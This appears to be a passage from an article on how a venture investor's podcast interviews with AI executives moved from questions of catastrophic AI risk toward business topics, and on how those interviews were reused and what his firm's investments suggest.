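On the day Bartlett's interview with Altman came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, also left and said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Bartlett had recorded the interview too early to ask Altman about any of this.

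Altman's worries have since become more specific. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he discussed why AI that persuades people by accident worries him more than AI that tries to take over.

### Business takes over

Bartlett kept inviting guests who worked on AI, but he asked them mainly how it would change software companies. Podfriend lists episodes with Ali Ghodsi of the data company Databricks on the AI "hype cycle" in November 2024 and with Aaron Levie of the storage company Box on AI in large businesses in March 2025. A few days after the Levie interview, Bartlett and his former co-host Zach Weinberg talked for more than 20 minutes about OpenAI's $40 billion funding round and whether the company could stay ahead of Google and Apple.

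Some risks came up, mostly ones a company can address. In January 2025, Marc Benioff of Salesforce talked for eight minutes about the balance between AI and human labor and for four about regulation and the future of AI. He argued that businesses have a moral obligation to retrain their employees.

Benioff returned in August 2025 to talk about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He told Bartlett that the agents had helped Salesforce cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The remark made headlines within days, and Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the workers to other jobs. That is a small share of the roughly 4,000 positions cut, and a fair test of what Benioff had said in January about retraining.

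Joe Hudson, an executive coach who works with OpenAI's research and computing teams, came closest to the earlier subject of any 2025 guest. In June, he and Bartlett talked for 11 minutes about coaching people in AI, a comparison with the Second World War, and whether to trust the technology.

Bartlett missed an opportunity in his interview with Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI board that oversees Altman. In September 2025, OpenAI was negotiating how much control its nonprofit parent would keep over the business. Bartlett and Taylor spent eight minutes on charging customers for results and 11 on getting companies to adopt AI, but none of the 14 topics listed in the notes covers OpenAI's safety or governance. Taylor may have agreed to talk only about his own company, Sierra, as guests with two jobs often do.

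The audience probably explains much of the change, because founders and software executives had to decide within months whether to rebuild their products around AI. Redpoint had a second podcast, Unsupervised Learning, which was devoted to AI and hosted by other people at the firm, including Patrick Chase. It was an obvious place for AI researchers to appear.

### How people used the interviews

Redpoint reused both of Bartlett's interviews with AI lab CEOs on its AI podcast, Unsupervised Learning. It ran the Amodei interview as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI, Leading Anthropic, and AI Doom Chances*, a title that emphasized the danger more than Bartlett's own. It ran the Altman interview six days after its first release, as *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) Talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024).

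Eleven days after Bartlett's interview with Amodei came out, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted Amodei's estimate to introduce a discussion of doomsday scenarios, without mentioning Bartlett's show. Newcomer added that even on Amodei's numbers, the most likely future was a more boring one.

The interviewing drew little criticism. RoboNuggets praised Bartlett for asking Altman "question after insightful question" and listed 11 takeaways. AI safety writers had less reason to discuss the Yudkowsky episode, because he had given several other long interviews that spring and they already knew most of his argument.

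Redpoint does not appear to have owned a stake in Stability AI, Anthropic or OpenAI when Bartlett interviewed their leaders. The episode notes list Snowflake, DraftKings, Twilio and Netflix among the firm's investments. The list is partial, but a venture firm would normally advertise a stake in a famous AI lab.

Redpoint has an indirect interest, because many of its software companies depend on the labs' models. When Eric Glyman of Ramp returned to the show in July 2024, he and Bartlett spent much of the interview on how Ramp uses AI. This time the notes called him a "portfolio founder". Companies like Ramp benefit when models get better and cheaper, and a long pause in AI development would slow those improvements.

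### What Bartlett thinks about the danger

Bartlett has not taken a clear public position on whether AI could destroy humanity. He came closest in the Yudkowsky notes, where he took the argument seriously enough to want to understand it and placed himself between the two camps. He called Yudkowsky brilliant and sincere, but that does not mean he agrees with him. His other public comments on AI are mostly about which companies will make money from it and what they are worth.

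His investments don't settle the question either. Someone who shared Amodei's estimate could reasonably keep buying shares in software companies, since there would still be at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the shares could do very well. Amodei himself runs an AI lab. Bartlett's job would be harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because a growth investor often waits five years or more for a return.
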